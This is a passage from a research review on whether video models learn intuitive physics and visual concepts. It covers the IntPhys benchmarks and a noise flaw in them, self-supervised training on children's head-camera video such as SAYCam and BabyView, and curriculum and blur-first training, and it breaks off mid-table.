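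To measure human performance, the researchers first showed people ten possible videos and then asked them to rate others one at a time. Three people rated each video, and the majority decided. The prediction models had an easier task, because they compared two matched videos:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
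| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos (generates video) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

V-JEPA's score fell from almost perfect to almost chance on IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues attribute much of the drop to memory, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in the earlier benchmarks. The moving camera cannot fully explain the drop, because the models also scored close to chance when the camera was fixed, and V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did better when it moved.

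### Choosing the settings that score best

The prediction models' scores depend on how many frames of context they receive and how many they must predict. Garrido and colleagues tried five context lengths and reported the best one for each property. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run in each column of their main-set results. They tested on the held-out set once, with the settings that had worked best overall.

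Reporting a model's best run raises its score even if the model is only guessing. The main set of IntPhys 2 has 506 pairs. If a program guessed at random in twelve independent runs, its best run would score about 53.6% on average, close to the scores of V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2. The real effect is probably smaller because different runs of one model are not independent, and Cosmos stayed below 50% even in its best run. On a subset of 50 pairs, however, the best of twelve random runs would average more than 61%, so scores for single principles or camera types need particular caution.

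Garrido and colleagues defend the choice by saying they wanted to know whether a model has the necessary information at all. The benchmarks also lacked separate data for choosing settings. They acknowledge that nobody tells an infant which property an experiment is testing, so they repeated their tests with two frames of context throughout. V-JEPA's scores dropped only a little. Choosing settings this way therefore cannot explain its high scores on the older tests, but it matters a great deal on IntPhys 2, where all the models' overall scores are between 48% and 58%.

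The largest of those scores, 57.5%, illustrates the problem. Bordes and colleagues reported it for the "huge" version of V-JEPA 2. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reported 52% for the same version, although it also used the best context length. A third group chose the settings on a different benchmark and got 53.8%, which is within the range expected by chance.

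### Training on what children see

Su and colleagues wanted to know whether the type of video was the problem. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three young children wore, and tested it on IntPhys 2 alongside three existing models:

| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | children's head cameras | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | over a million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
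| VideoMAE | children's head cameras | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 0.54 |

Random guessing on 506 pairs would usually score between about 0.46 and 0.54. The order of the four models therefore means nothing, and the result does not show that children's video is worse than instructional video. Su and colleagues also found that a model's surprise rose and fell almost identically during the possible and impossible versions of an event, so a little noise could determine which version had the higher average.

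Training on realistic video did not raise this architecture's score much above chance. The experiment cannot show which training video is best, because a test on which every model scores near chance cannot detect a modest advantage. InfLevel would have been more informative, since V-JEPA has scored well above chance on InfLevel's permanence test. The model also had only 472 hours of video to learn from, far less than a child sees in the first year. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by connecting what they see with their own movements, which the recordings do not capture.

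### A flaw in the original test

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, November 2026), by another Meta team, reported that a program with no knowledge of objects, motion or physics could solve 99.8% of the IntPhys pairs. Until then, the gap between IntPhys and IntPhys 2 had seemed to be a matter of difficulty.

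The flaw came from how the original videos were made. To show one object becoming two behind a screen, for example, the designers joined the start of one possible video to the end of another. Each video had its own noise of one or two grey levels out of 255, which is too faint for people to see but changes abruptly at the join. The detector finds the frame where the two videos of a pair first differ, then labels as impossible whichever video's still background changes more at that frame. When a screen hides the event, the noise changes seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything impossible.

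Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the videos by copying pixels from the possible version wherever the two were within three grey levels of each other. The physical events stayed the same, but most of the scores fell:

| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% |
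| AVJ-WM (the team's own model) | 99.4% | 70.8% |

The team did not rerun Garrido's V-JEPA model, which produced the 98% result. But under the more lenient official scoring method, V-JEPA 2.1 scores 100% on the original videos and only 64.6% on the repaired ones. Garrido's model probably relied on the noise to a similar extent.

One of Garrido's own results is easier to explain by the noise than by knowledge of physics. When an object broke continuity behind a screen, people chose the wrong video in 40% of pairs, an earlier model that used object masks in 47%, and V-JEPA in 0.2%. The comparison between the two models, which had looked like clear evidence for learning from raw video over building in objects, was probably unfair because a model that works from masks has much less access to faint background noise. The 128-hour result is now uncertain too, because it came from the same benchmark.

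Garrido's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. On the repaired videos, random guessing would score within about 1.2 points of 50%, so every model in the table still shows some sensitivity to impossible events without built-in objects. The flaw does not affect the results on InfLevel's filmed scenes, where V-JEPA 2.1 reaches 80.6% on the continuity test, which Garrido's group called permanence. Models can therefore learn something about object persistence from video alone, though much less reliably than the 98% score suggested.

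### Where the tests stand in late 2026

On IntPhys 2, models' surprise still does not reliably distinguish impossible events from possible ones. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested nine video models, including V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and their own, and all scored between 47% and 54%. Larger models and longer training made no difference. Adding sound did not improve visual physics either. Their model scored 66.0% on the repaired IntPhys when trained with sound and 68.2% when trained without it. This is slight evidence against the idea that models only need another sense, but it doesn't test Su's suggestion about movement.

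PhiZero (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicts changes in a scene as a sequence of learned symbols, scored 56.3%. Its measure of surprise is how low a probability it assigns to the sequence. The part that makes the predictions started out as a vision-language model, so it did not learn from video alone.

Some models may contain information that their prediction error does not reveal. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to judge whether a single IntPhys 2 video was possible, using the internal values of several video models. The probes scored roughly 55% to 68%, depending on the model and the principle. Because a probe learns from labelled examples of possible and impossible videos, part of its success may come from the labels or from cues unrelated to physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026)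 argues that a benchmark score alone cannot fully separate knowledge of physics from a general ability to follow events over time.

The best results come from general-purpose models that answer in words and judge videos one at a time, as people do. GPT-6 Astra scores 77.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.6%, according to the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, cited by Villar-Corrales and colleagues. The best such model in the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. Ordinary large-scale training has therefore closed about half of the gap to human performance in under a year and a half. It is unclear from the scores whether the improvement came from video, text or something else in the training.

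IntPhys-X, a newer test introduced by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, shows that models are still far from being able to track a hidden object. In one part, a ball lies under one of three cups. The model first sees and hears the cups being swapped, with a different sound for each kind of swap, and then has to work out from the sounds alone where the ball ends up. People are right 84% of the time, and no model beats chance. Gemini 4 Argon does better, at 61%, on a related task that it can solve by counting sounds without tracking their order.

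Unlike PLATO, none of the models compared on IntPhys 2 starts with a scene already divided into objects. The benchmark results show that learning by prediction from raw video is not yet enough, but none of these studies tested whether built-in objects would help. That experiment is now easier to run because ready-made programs can outline objects in realistic video. A fair test would train two models on the same footage, give object masks to only one, and choose the settings for both on separate data.

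## What self-supervised models learn from children's head-camera video

The video models in the previous section learned mostly from footage that adults had shot and chosen. An infant learns from a narrower range of input, seeing the same few rooms, people and toys from a head that keeps moving. Researchers can approximate this input with cameras that children wear at home. They can then use the video to test how much a network with few built-in assumptions can learn from what a child sees.

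### SAYCam and BabyView

Most of this research uses two collections of recordings. The older one is *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021). Three children, two in the United States and one in Australia, wore a camera on a headband for about two hours a week. They were six to eight months old at the first recording and 24 to 31 months old at the last. Counts of usable video vary, but most training studies use a little over 470 hours. A child awake for ten hours a day sees about 35 times as much each week as the camera recorded.

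In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) set out to collect better video than SAYCam's, from more families. SAYCam's video is low in resolution and often blurred, has a timestamp on every frame, and tends to cut off the child's hands and whatever they are holding. All three mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had siblings. For BabyView, 31 families attached a sports camera to a child's safety helmet, with the camera turned to give a tall picture that takes in both an adult's face and a toy in the child's hands. The 2025 release has 868 hours of video, from children between five months and three years old. The sample is still unusual, since 24 of the families include a parent with a graduate degree and nearly all live in the United States. Parents also chose when to record and could delete anything afterwards.

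Both collections miss the first five months of life. By five months, infants already perceive a half-hidden moving rod as a single object, so the recordings cannot show whether a three-month-old's view would be enough to learn this. The recordings also contain no touch data, and a single camera cannot reproduce the slightly different views of two eyes. BabyView includes measurements of the child's head movements, but the networks described here did not use them.

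A head camera also shows only roughly where the child is looking. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites measurements in which 80% of infants' and children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. In BabyView's field of view, a circle with that radius takes up about a sixth of the frame, so when a network trains on whole frames, much of its input comes from the edge of the child's vision. This may help explain why following toddlers' gaze helped in *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, which used eye-tracking data from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers to crop the frames around the point of gaze.

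The scenes are repetitive as well. Yang (2025) ran an object detector over BabyView and found that a small set of objects dominates what children see. Children also tended to learn the words for common objects earlier.

### Generic networks and the gap to curated images

The main earlier finding comes from *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2024). Inductive biases are built-in preferences, such as those that Ullman's group thought necessary for learning about hands. Orhan and Lake trained standard networks on SAYCam, usually on one child's video at a time. Their best method, DINO, trains the network to give similar codes to two altered views of the same frame, such as two different crops. It uses no labels and gives no special treatment to objects, agents or motion.

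To find out what the codes contained, they froze each network and tested it on nine tasks, such as naming objects, naming places and marking which pixels belong to which kind of thing. In each test they either compared the codes directly or trained one extra layer on labelled examples. They then expressed the scores as a share of what the same kind of network achieved after training on ImageNet, a curated collection of over a million photographs:

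| Training material | Average score relative to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, all of it | 100% |
| YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| First child, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, one tenth | 69.7% |
| Second child, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Third child, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| No training | 18.6% |

Training on one child's video worked almost as well as training on all three children's video combined. Video from adults' head cameras was no better, so the gap between head-camera video and curated photographs is not specific to children. In the preprint, Orhan and Lake (2023) estimate that the video amounts to only a few weeks of visual experience, which makes 70% a respectable score.

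The network trained without labels on the first child's video gave similar codes to different kinds of dog, and it also grouped vehicles together and food together. It was worse than the ImageNet network at separating an object from its background. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may have to see objects against many backgrounds to learn this, and a child's home offers few. They trained a second type of network to complete pictures. Given the top half of an object, it could continue the colour, texture and rough outline, but it could not draw plausible legs for a dog.

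More video of the same kind did little to close the gap. Long and colleagues trained DINOv2, a newer version of the method, and tested how often it named ImageNet photographs correctly using one additional trained layer. It scored 52.5% after training on SAYCam and 53.3% after they added the first 430 hours of BabyView, with no further gain from the remaining BabyView video. The same design trained on ImageNet scored 77.6%. By extending the trend, the researchers estimated that the network would need more than ten million hours of head-camera video, or about 2,700 years of waking life, to match people.

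That estimate extrapolates a line far beyond the data, and the test favors networks trained on ImageNet. Toddlers could not name all of ImageNet's thousand categories either. The gap was much smaller for judging depth, where the average error was 0.505 with both children's collections and 0.456 with ImageNet. This is some reason to expect networks trained on children's video to learn more about the layout and movement of things than about their names.

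### Predicting one frame from another

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on layout and movement. It develops the approach of the group's 2025 paper, changing both what the network learns to do and how the researchers get answers from it.

Each training example consists of two frames, *f*₁ and *f*₂, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The program cuts each frame into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The network, Ψ, receives all of *f*₁ but only 10% of the patches of *f*₂, about 102, chosen at random. It has to produce the rest of *f*₂:

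- prediction = Ψ(*f*₁, 10% of *f*₂)
- loss = average of ‖*f*₂ − prediction‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the real and predicted pixels in the hidden patches. Training adjusts the weights to minimize this loss.

Suppose someone slides a red cup to the left. The first frame shows what the cup and the table look like. The few patches from the second frame might show part of the handle in a new place and part of the table in its old one, which is enough to show how far the cup moved but not what the whole cup looks like. To fill in the rest of the second frame, the network has to combine the cup's appearance from the first frame with its movement from the second. It must also have learned that the cup moves with its handle and that the table stays where it is.

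The network learns to separate appearance from motion without being explicitly trained to, because the uneven masking makes this the best way to reduce the error. If the program instead hid 90% of both frames, any visible patch might be the only clue both to what something looks like and to where it went.

To check how much those few patches contribute, the researchers measured the network's error on 100 internet clips, counting only patches they never revealed. Showing the network ten patches of the second frame cut the error by 65%, and showing it a tenth of the frame's patches cut the error by about 90%. For a network trained with 90% of each frame hidden, a tenth of the patches cut the error by 82%.

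### Perturb, compare and aggregate

The trained network can only fill in frames. To extract other information, Aw and colleagues make a small change to its input (perturb), take the difference between its outputs with and without the change (compare), and reduce that difference to an answer (aggregate).

The simplest use of this procedure is to measure optical flow between two frames. The program paints a small white dot on a point in the first frame and has the network predict the second frame twice, once with the dot and once without. The two predictions differ most where the network has moved the dot. If the dot was on the tip of a dog's nose and the largest difference is at a point 12 pixels to the right of it, the nose moved 12 pixels to the right.

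To judge depth, the program applies the same dot procedure to two photographs that side-by-side cameras took at the same moment. Nearby things shift more between the two views than distant ones, so the program judges whichever of two points shifts more to be nearer. The network had never trained on such pairs, because each child wore only one camera.

To find the outline of an object in a still picture, the program creates a movement that never happened:

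1. It gives the network the picture as the first frame.
2. It copies a patch from the object, say the cup's handle, to a position 25 to 35 pixels away in the otherwise hidden second frame.
3. It reveals the corners of the second frame unchanged, as a sign that the camera has not moved.
4. The network fills in the rest. If it has learned that cups hold together, it draws the whole cup in the new position and leaves the table where it was.
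5. The program measures the flow between the original picture and the imagined one, using the dot procedure.
6. It keeps the pixels that moved by more than some threshold, repeats the nudge in eight directions and combines the results into one outline.

The infants in Kellman and Spelke's study perceived a single rod only if they saw its two ends move together. This procedure applies the same test to a motionless scene by having the network predict what would move together. The step with the corners is needed because a shifted patch could otherwise mean that the camera had turned, which should shift everything.

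The physics test applies the same kind of nudge to real events. The network receives a photograph of a hand and one or two objects on a table, plus a patch showing where the hand is a moment later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The program can then use flow and segmentation to work out which object moved and how far. It also uses flow to do the segmentation and to estimate depth.

### Results from 868 hours and from one child

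The researchers trained a network of 170 million parameters and another of one billion on the full BabyView release. Their copy includes some recordings of three- to five-year-olds at a preschool. They compared these networks with others that learned from the same video, and with the same design trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video from the internet and research collections:

| Model and training video | Flow | Depth | Outlines | Physics |
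|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model (170 million), children's | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 | 94% |
| World model (1 billion), children's | 65.0% | 89.3% | 0.500 | 95% |
| World model (1 billion), varied | 74.0% | 96.1% | 0.610 | 100% |
| DINOv3, children's | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.484 | – |
| V-JEPA 2, children's | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.373 | 37% |
| Best specialised system tested | 62.5% | 100% | 0.622 | – |

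The flow score is the share of points the model places within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. The outline score is the area shared by the true and predicted outlines divided by the total area they cover. If a prediction covers 80 pixels of a 100-pixel object and 20 pixels outside it, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

These are strong results for a network trained without labels. On flow, the larger world model beat systems trained on labelled motion. Some of the comparisons favoured it, though. Every system in the flow test received only two frames, often about 30 frames apart in the original video. CoTracker3, which is built to follow points through a whole clip, scored 58.0% with two frames but 74.5% with the full video. In the depth test, many of the other systems received a single photograph, while the world model received two views.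 The one specialised system that also used two views made no mistakes. The depth test had only 103 questions, so the difference between the two world models is just five answers.

The most important comparison for outlines is DINOv3, which learned from the same children's video with a generic method and scored 0.484, almost as much as the world models. With larger input images it scored 0.519, slightly more than either world model. Children's video therefore contains enough information for a generic network to group the parts of an object. However, the researchers chose DINOv3's settings on the test itself, which favours it.

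A model passed the physics test if its prediction was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. The world model was given the hand's path, so it might sometimes have passed just by drawing the hand in the right place. A stricter measure covers only the object that the hand moved. On that measure, the larger network got the motion roughly right in 91% of cases. It did best when one object had to move as a whole or a second object had to stay still, and worst when one object rested on another (83% to 84%). V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pixels, so the researchers scored its predicted codes. After training on children's video, its predictions were usually closer to the starting picture than to the real outcome.

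The group then trained the design on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. At ten waking hours a day, that is about two weeks of experience. This network and a version trained on the recordings only once, in order of age, both performed about as well on most tasks as the network trained on all the children. If the standard single-child network trained for the usual number of steps, it used each frame about seven times, far fewer times than the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional video.

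Variety still made a difference. The larger network drew outlines much better than the smaller one on the varied video (0.610 against 0.522), but no better on children's video (0.500 against 0.496). Repetitive scenes may be enough for a small network but give a large one little more to learn.

### The training objective and the readout

The good results could come from what the network learned or from how the researchers extracted answers from it. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues trained the 170-million-parameter network on BabyView either with the uneven masking or with 90% of each frame hidden. They then tested each trained network with both the perturb-and-compare procedure and feature matching, a simpler method that looks for patches with similar internal codes.

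| Masking in training | Readout | Flow | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second frame only | Perturb and compare | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| Second frame only | Feature matching | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| Both frames | Perturb and compare | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| Both frames | Feature matching | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.379 |

Combining the better masking with the better readout gave the best results on every task, but which of the two mattered more depended on the task. For depth, the better masking improved results by 22 points with the better readout, while the better readout improved them by 7 points with the better masking. For outlines, the readout mattered more, and the masking made little difference when the researchers used perturb and compare.

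The researchers propose that only uneven masking concentrates information about movement in a few patches, which can then be used to perturb the scene. The depth scores fit this explanation well, but the flow and outline scores fit it less well. On those two tasks, the network trained with both frames hidden gained more from the perturb-and-compare readout than the standard network did, though its final scores were lower. Evidently it also had patches that could be used this way.

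### The order in which abilities appear

During training, the researchers repeatedly tested the smaller network and recorded when each ability had made half, and then 80%, of its total improvement:

| Ability | Half of the improvement | 80% of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3.3% of training | 4.6% of training |
| Physics | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Flow | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Outlines | 12.6% | at least 69.8% |

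Aw and colleagues warn against comparing this order with the order in which infants develop yet, because the model's order partly reflects how hard each test is, how it is scored and how soon a model reaches the top score. The table supports their warning, since flow comes before physics by one criterion and after it by the other. The 80% point for flow is also very uncertain, with a range from 5% to 64% of training. Depth matures before flow, although the depth procedure relies on flow. A rough measurement is enough to tell which of two points is nearer, while the flow test rewards precision to a single pixel.

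Training time does not correspond to a child's age either, because the standard run mixes recordings of infants and older children. A real comparison would need matched tests for children and models at each stage, which the researchers name as future work.

They also tested how well each network's internal values predict the recorded responses of human and monkey brains to pictures. A score of 1 is roughly the most that noise in the recordings allows. In the higher visual areas, the two world models trained on children's video averaged 0.97 and 1.01, and V-JEPA 2 trained on the same video averaged 0.96. The standard V-JEPA 2, trained on a far larger and more varied set, scored highest at 1.07. Training on children's video instead lowered the world model's score less than it lowered V-JEPA 2's.

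### What the network learned and what its designers supplied

The world model starts with random weights and no division of the scene into objects, unlike PLATO, which received an outline of every object. The world model learns that a handle moves with its cup entirely from video. This counts against the view that a learner must start with object representations to acquire anything like them.

The designers did supply the procedures that turn this knowledge into answers. The outline procedure defines an object as whatever moves together, which is close to Spelke's principle that objects are cohesive. The depth procedure uses the rule that near things shift more between two views. People also choose which patch to nudge, mark where the hand went and signal that the camera is still. In this respect the procedures resemble the containment rule that Ullman's group wrote by hand, although here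 one method covers several abilities.

Aw and colleagues describe their position as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the network's structure, learning rule and readout procedures are innate but its knowledge of the world is learned. They suggest that evolution may have wired the readout procedures into the brain, or that children may learn them or construct them when needed. They also argue that every test of a network needs some instructions, including the feature matching they applied to the other models. That is a good defence of the comparison between models, but there is so far no evidence that infants have these procedures.

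The tests cover only some early concepts, including cohesion, support and the transfer of force by contact, but not containment, agents or goals. They also leave out object permanence, because a network that receives two frames has no memory of what went behind a screen. The researchers consider permanence mainly a test of memory and prefer to test physical reasoning separately. Separating them is reasonable for diagnosing a model, but permanence is one of the abilities that people who believe in innate object knowledge most want explained.

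One observation relevant to agents is that when the network predicts a moving object, its later layers draw more on the patches that show the hand than on those that show the background, even though the program reveals both. The network has apparently learned that hands help predict what objects will do, an assumption built into the program that learned from mover events. But the researchers caution that such measurements are an indirect guide to what a network computes. A network could also rely on the hand's position without any notion of a goal.

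The work also does not test the proposal that early concepts should help a model learn harder ones. The network produces outlines and flow but does not use them in further learning. Aw and colleagues suggest feeding them back into the predictor, so that each new ability could improve the next round of training. This would directly test the proposal on natural video, using concepts that the model had extracted without labels.

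### Linking what children see to what they hear

The world model does not learn what kinds of things exist or what they are called. The sound in the recordings might help, because caregivers talk about what is going on. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the speech in BabyView matches the pictures. They used an existing model to rate how well each utterance fitted its accompanying frame, then shuffled the utterances and rated the random pairs. They then calculated how far the two sets of ratings differed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

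They also trained two kinds of vision-language model on each of four collections of similar size. One learns to match pictures with text, and the other learns to write captions. The test contained about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using only words from each model's own training material. Guessing would score 50%:

| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
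|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost nothing about words from BabyView. Much of what caregivers say does not describe the scene. Wang and colleagues note that the speech in SAYCam consists largely of simple instructions and descriptions, and an instruction such as "come here" does not refer to anything in view. Transcription also adds noise. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) analysed 325 hours of speech from 19 BabyView families, and the transcription software made about 35 errors for every 100 words.

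To test whether the poor match was to blame, Lin and colleagues shuffled the captions of a growing share of the photographs. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions were shuffled, and to chance when all of them were. The captioning model was less robust and fell almost to chance with three-quarters shuffled. The match clearly matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because even with three-quarters of its captions shuffled, the matching model did better than the one trained on instructional videos. The photographs themselves must have been easier to learn from.

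Lin and colleagues credit Vong and colleagues (2024) with showing that a model can learn to associate words with objects from 61 hours of one child's video, but say it is unclear how robust and general such learning is. They propose that future models also use other help that children have, by following references to past and future events, connecting words with actions, and using social cues such as pointing and the direction of a speaker's gaze. A model that learned gaze direction as Ullman's program did could narrow down which visible object a caregiver is naming.

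## Training in the order of infant experience

Most of the training runs described so far ignored the order in which the children's recordings were made. The program picked clips at random, so a network could train on a two-year-old's trip to the park before a six-month-old's view from a high chair. Infants have these experiences in sequence, and their eyesight improves over the same period.

Researchers have used two methods to test whether the order of training itself helps. One trains networks on head-camera video sorted by the infant's age. The other uses ordinary pictures that start out blurred and pale, roughly as a newborn would see them, and gradually become clear. Both methods control the order of the images but not the order in which the network learns concepts. No network in these experiments learned what an agent is before learning what a goal is, so the results are only indirectly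 relevant to Treger and Ullman's proposal.

### Starting small

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network failed when it received the full language from the start, including sentences in which a clause separated the verb from its subject. It succeeded when it began with simple sentences, or when Elman limited its memory at first and extended it later. He called this "the importance of starting small" and suggested that children's limitations might help them learn language.

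Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported a contrary result in 1999. Their networks learned a similar language without starting on simple sentences. As they made the language more like English, by restricting which words could sensibly go together, starting with simple sentences began to hinder learning.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took up the idea again in 2009 and named it curriculum learning. One of their networks classified shapes better if it trained on regular ones, such as squares and circles, before rectangles and ellipses. Later tests on standard image collections were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared thousands of orderings and found that easy-first, hard-first and random orders gave nearly the same results. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong. Training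 time also matters for infant video.

### Video sorted by the infant's age

*Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) used recordings that start at a younger age than those in SAYCam or BabyView. Infants wore the cameras at home with no experimenter present. The researchers chose ten infants aged two to four months, who had little control of their posture; ten aged six to eight months, who were learning to sit and crawl; and nine aged ten to twelve months, who were beginning to walk. Each group supplied about 40 hours of video.

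The main network was VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of short clips. It trained in three stages, each with 5,000 updates on about 13 hours of video. One version started with video from the youngest infants and ended with the oldest, and another used the reverse order. A third received a mixture of ages at every stage. A fourth began with video from adults' head cameras and continued with video from the middle and oldest infants. The researchers ran each version three times, with a different portion of the video each time.

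They tested the networks on clips of ten hand actions with everyday objects, and on YouTube clips of 101 activities such as biking. In one version of the test, an answer was correct if the most similar clip in a labelled set showed the same action. An untrained network scored 10.1% on the hand actions and 10.7% on the activities. The trained networks scored:

| Order of training | Hand actions, after stage 1 / 2 / 3 | Activities, after stage 1 / 2 / 3 |
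|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 14.9% / 21.3% / 21.8% | 19.3% / 22.3% / 24.2% |
| Oldest to youngest | 10.1% / 10.7% / 17.7% | 10.7% / 10.6% / 20.8% |
| Ages mixed | 11.7% / 16.5% / 20.7% | 12.5% / 17.3% / 22.8% |
| Adults, then middle and oldest infants | 10.5% / 14.3% / 19.1% | 12.3% / 15.8% / 21.7% |

After two stages, the network that started with the oldest infants was hardly better than an untrained one. It made almost all its progress in the last stage, when it was trained on the youngest infants' video. Even so, it finished behind the network that started with adults and was never trained on that video.

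The infant-like order beat the reversed order by about four points on hand actions and three on activities, but the mixture by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. With three runs of each, this is fairly good evidence that a bad order can impair a network's learning, and weaker evidence that the infant's order is better than no order. The advantage over the reversed order was also smaller with two other self-supervised methods, which learn from pairs of single frames.

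### Slow scenes and the choice of optimiser

The youngest infants' video may be a good place to start because it is simple. Three-month-olds cannot crawl or walk, so their view changes slowly, and they prefer to look at plain scenes with a few strong edges. To compare age groups, Sheybani and colleagues counted how many basic patterns they needed to reproduce small, two-frame patches of video with an error of 5%. They needed 12 for the youngest group and 33 for the oldest. The two groups looked alike when they repeated the analysis on single frames, so this difference came from movement.

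The researchers then removed these differences and trained the networks again. In one condition, each clip contained only a single frame, so nothing moved. In another, they selected frames in which edges took up about 6% of the pixels, whatever the infant's age. Either change closed most of the gap between training in the infant-like order and training in the reverse order. The youngest infants' video therefore seems to have helped because it was slow and simple, and other slow, simple video might work as well.

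The effect of order also depended on how the network updated its weights. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a common method that adjusts the update size separately for each weight, the two orders ended with comparable scores at recognising toys. The reversed order also nearly caught up when its final stage was longer. Sheybani and colleagues acknowledge that order matters less as training goes on, which agrees with what Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found for labelled images.

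They suggest that critical periods, the early windows in which abnormal input damages an animal's sight in ways that later experience cannot fully repair, may arise partly from the nature of early experience and not only from changes in the brain. That interpretation is weakened by the fact that more training repaired most of the deficit in these networks.

### One child's video in order

Aw and colleagues trained a zero-shot world model on one child's video. The model did about as well when trained on the recordings once, in order of age, as when trained on them in random order. Within the age order, the researchers shuffled ten-second clips over windows of five minutes, thirty minutes or one day, to roughly imitate how a brain might mix recent experiences, for example during sleep. All three window lengths gave similar results.

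The researchers were mainly checking for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when new training material replaces the old. Children have experiences in a fixed order, so a model of a child has to be able to learn from them in that order. This model could, but training in age order brought no visible benefit.

That does not contradict Sheybani's result, because the recordings began at nine months, close to the age of Sheybani's oldest group. If the benefit comes from the slow scenes of the first few months, this child's recordings started too late to include them. Aw and colleagues also used AdamW, and Sheybani's two orders performed equally well with that method. Their comparison also varied repetition as well as order, since only the shuffled network saw the recordings more than once. A single pass in random order would show whether age order made up for the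 lack of repetition.

### Eyesight that improves during training

A head camera records a sharp, colourful picture at every age, but a two-month-old sees less detail and colour. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) reports that newborns' acuity is typically worse than 20/600, which means they can see at 20 feet only what an adult with normal sight could see from more than 600 feet. Acuity reaches the adult level over the next few years. Sensitivity to contrast and colour also starts low.

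Some researchers think that infants' blurred early vision is useful. Without fine detail, the brain has to combine information from large areas of the image, and it may continue to do so once detail arrives. In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues found a similar effect in face-recognition networks. Networks trained first on blurred faces combined information over larger areas and recognised faces better than those that weren't. The group relates this to children who gained sight late and so skipped the blurred phase.

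Alessandro Achille and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year. In their experiments, blurring the images early in training permanently reduced a network's accuracy. They compared this loss to the lasting damage in kittens deprived of sight in one eye.

Newer studies mostly use two measures that ordinary accuracy leaves out. One is the number of errors on corrupted pictures, which researchers spoil with noise, snow or heavy compression, for example. The other is shape bias. Researchers make pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin, and count how often a network names each:

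shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report shape-bias scores of about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4, so they rely mainly on texture.

### Blur first

Raj and Gandhi's main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures of ten kinds of object. The network went through the training pictures 200 times, with heavy blur for the first 13 passes, lighter blur for the next 27 and sharp pictures for the remaining 160. To prevent forgetting, the program kept replaying the earlier blur levels in proportion to the number of passes each had lasted, so it still blurred a fifth of the pictures in the last phase.

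The researchers compared this schedule with several others:

| Training | Errors on clean pictures | Errors on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blurred first, with replay | 6.6% | 17.6% |
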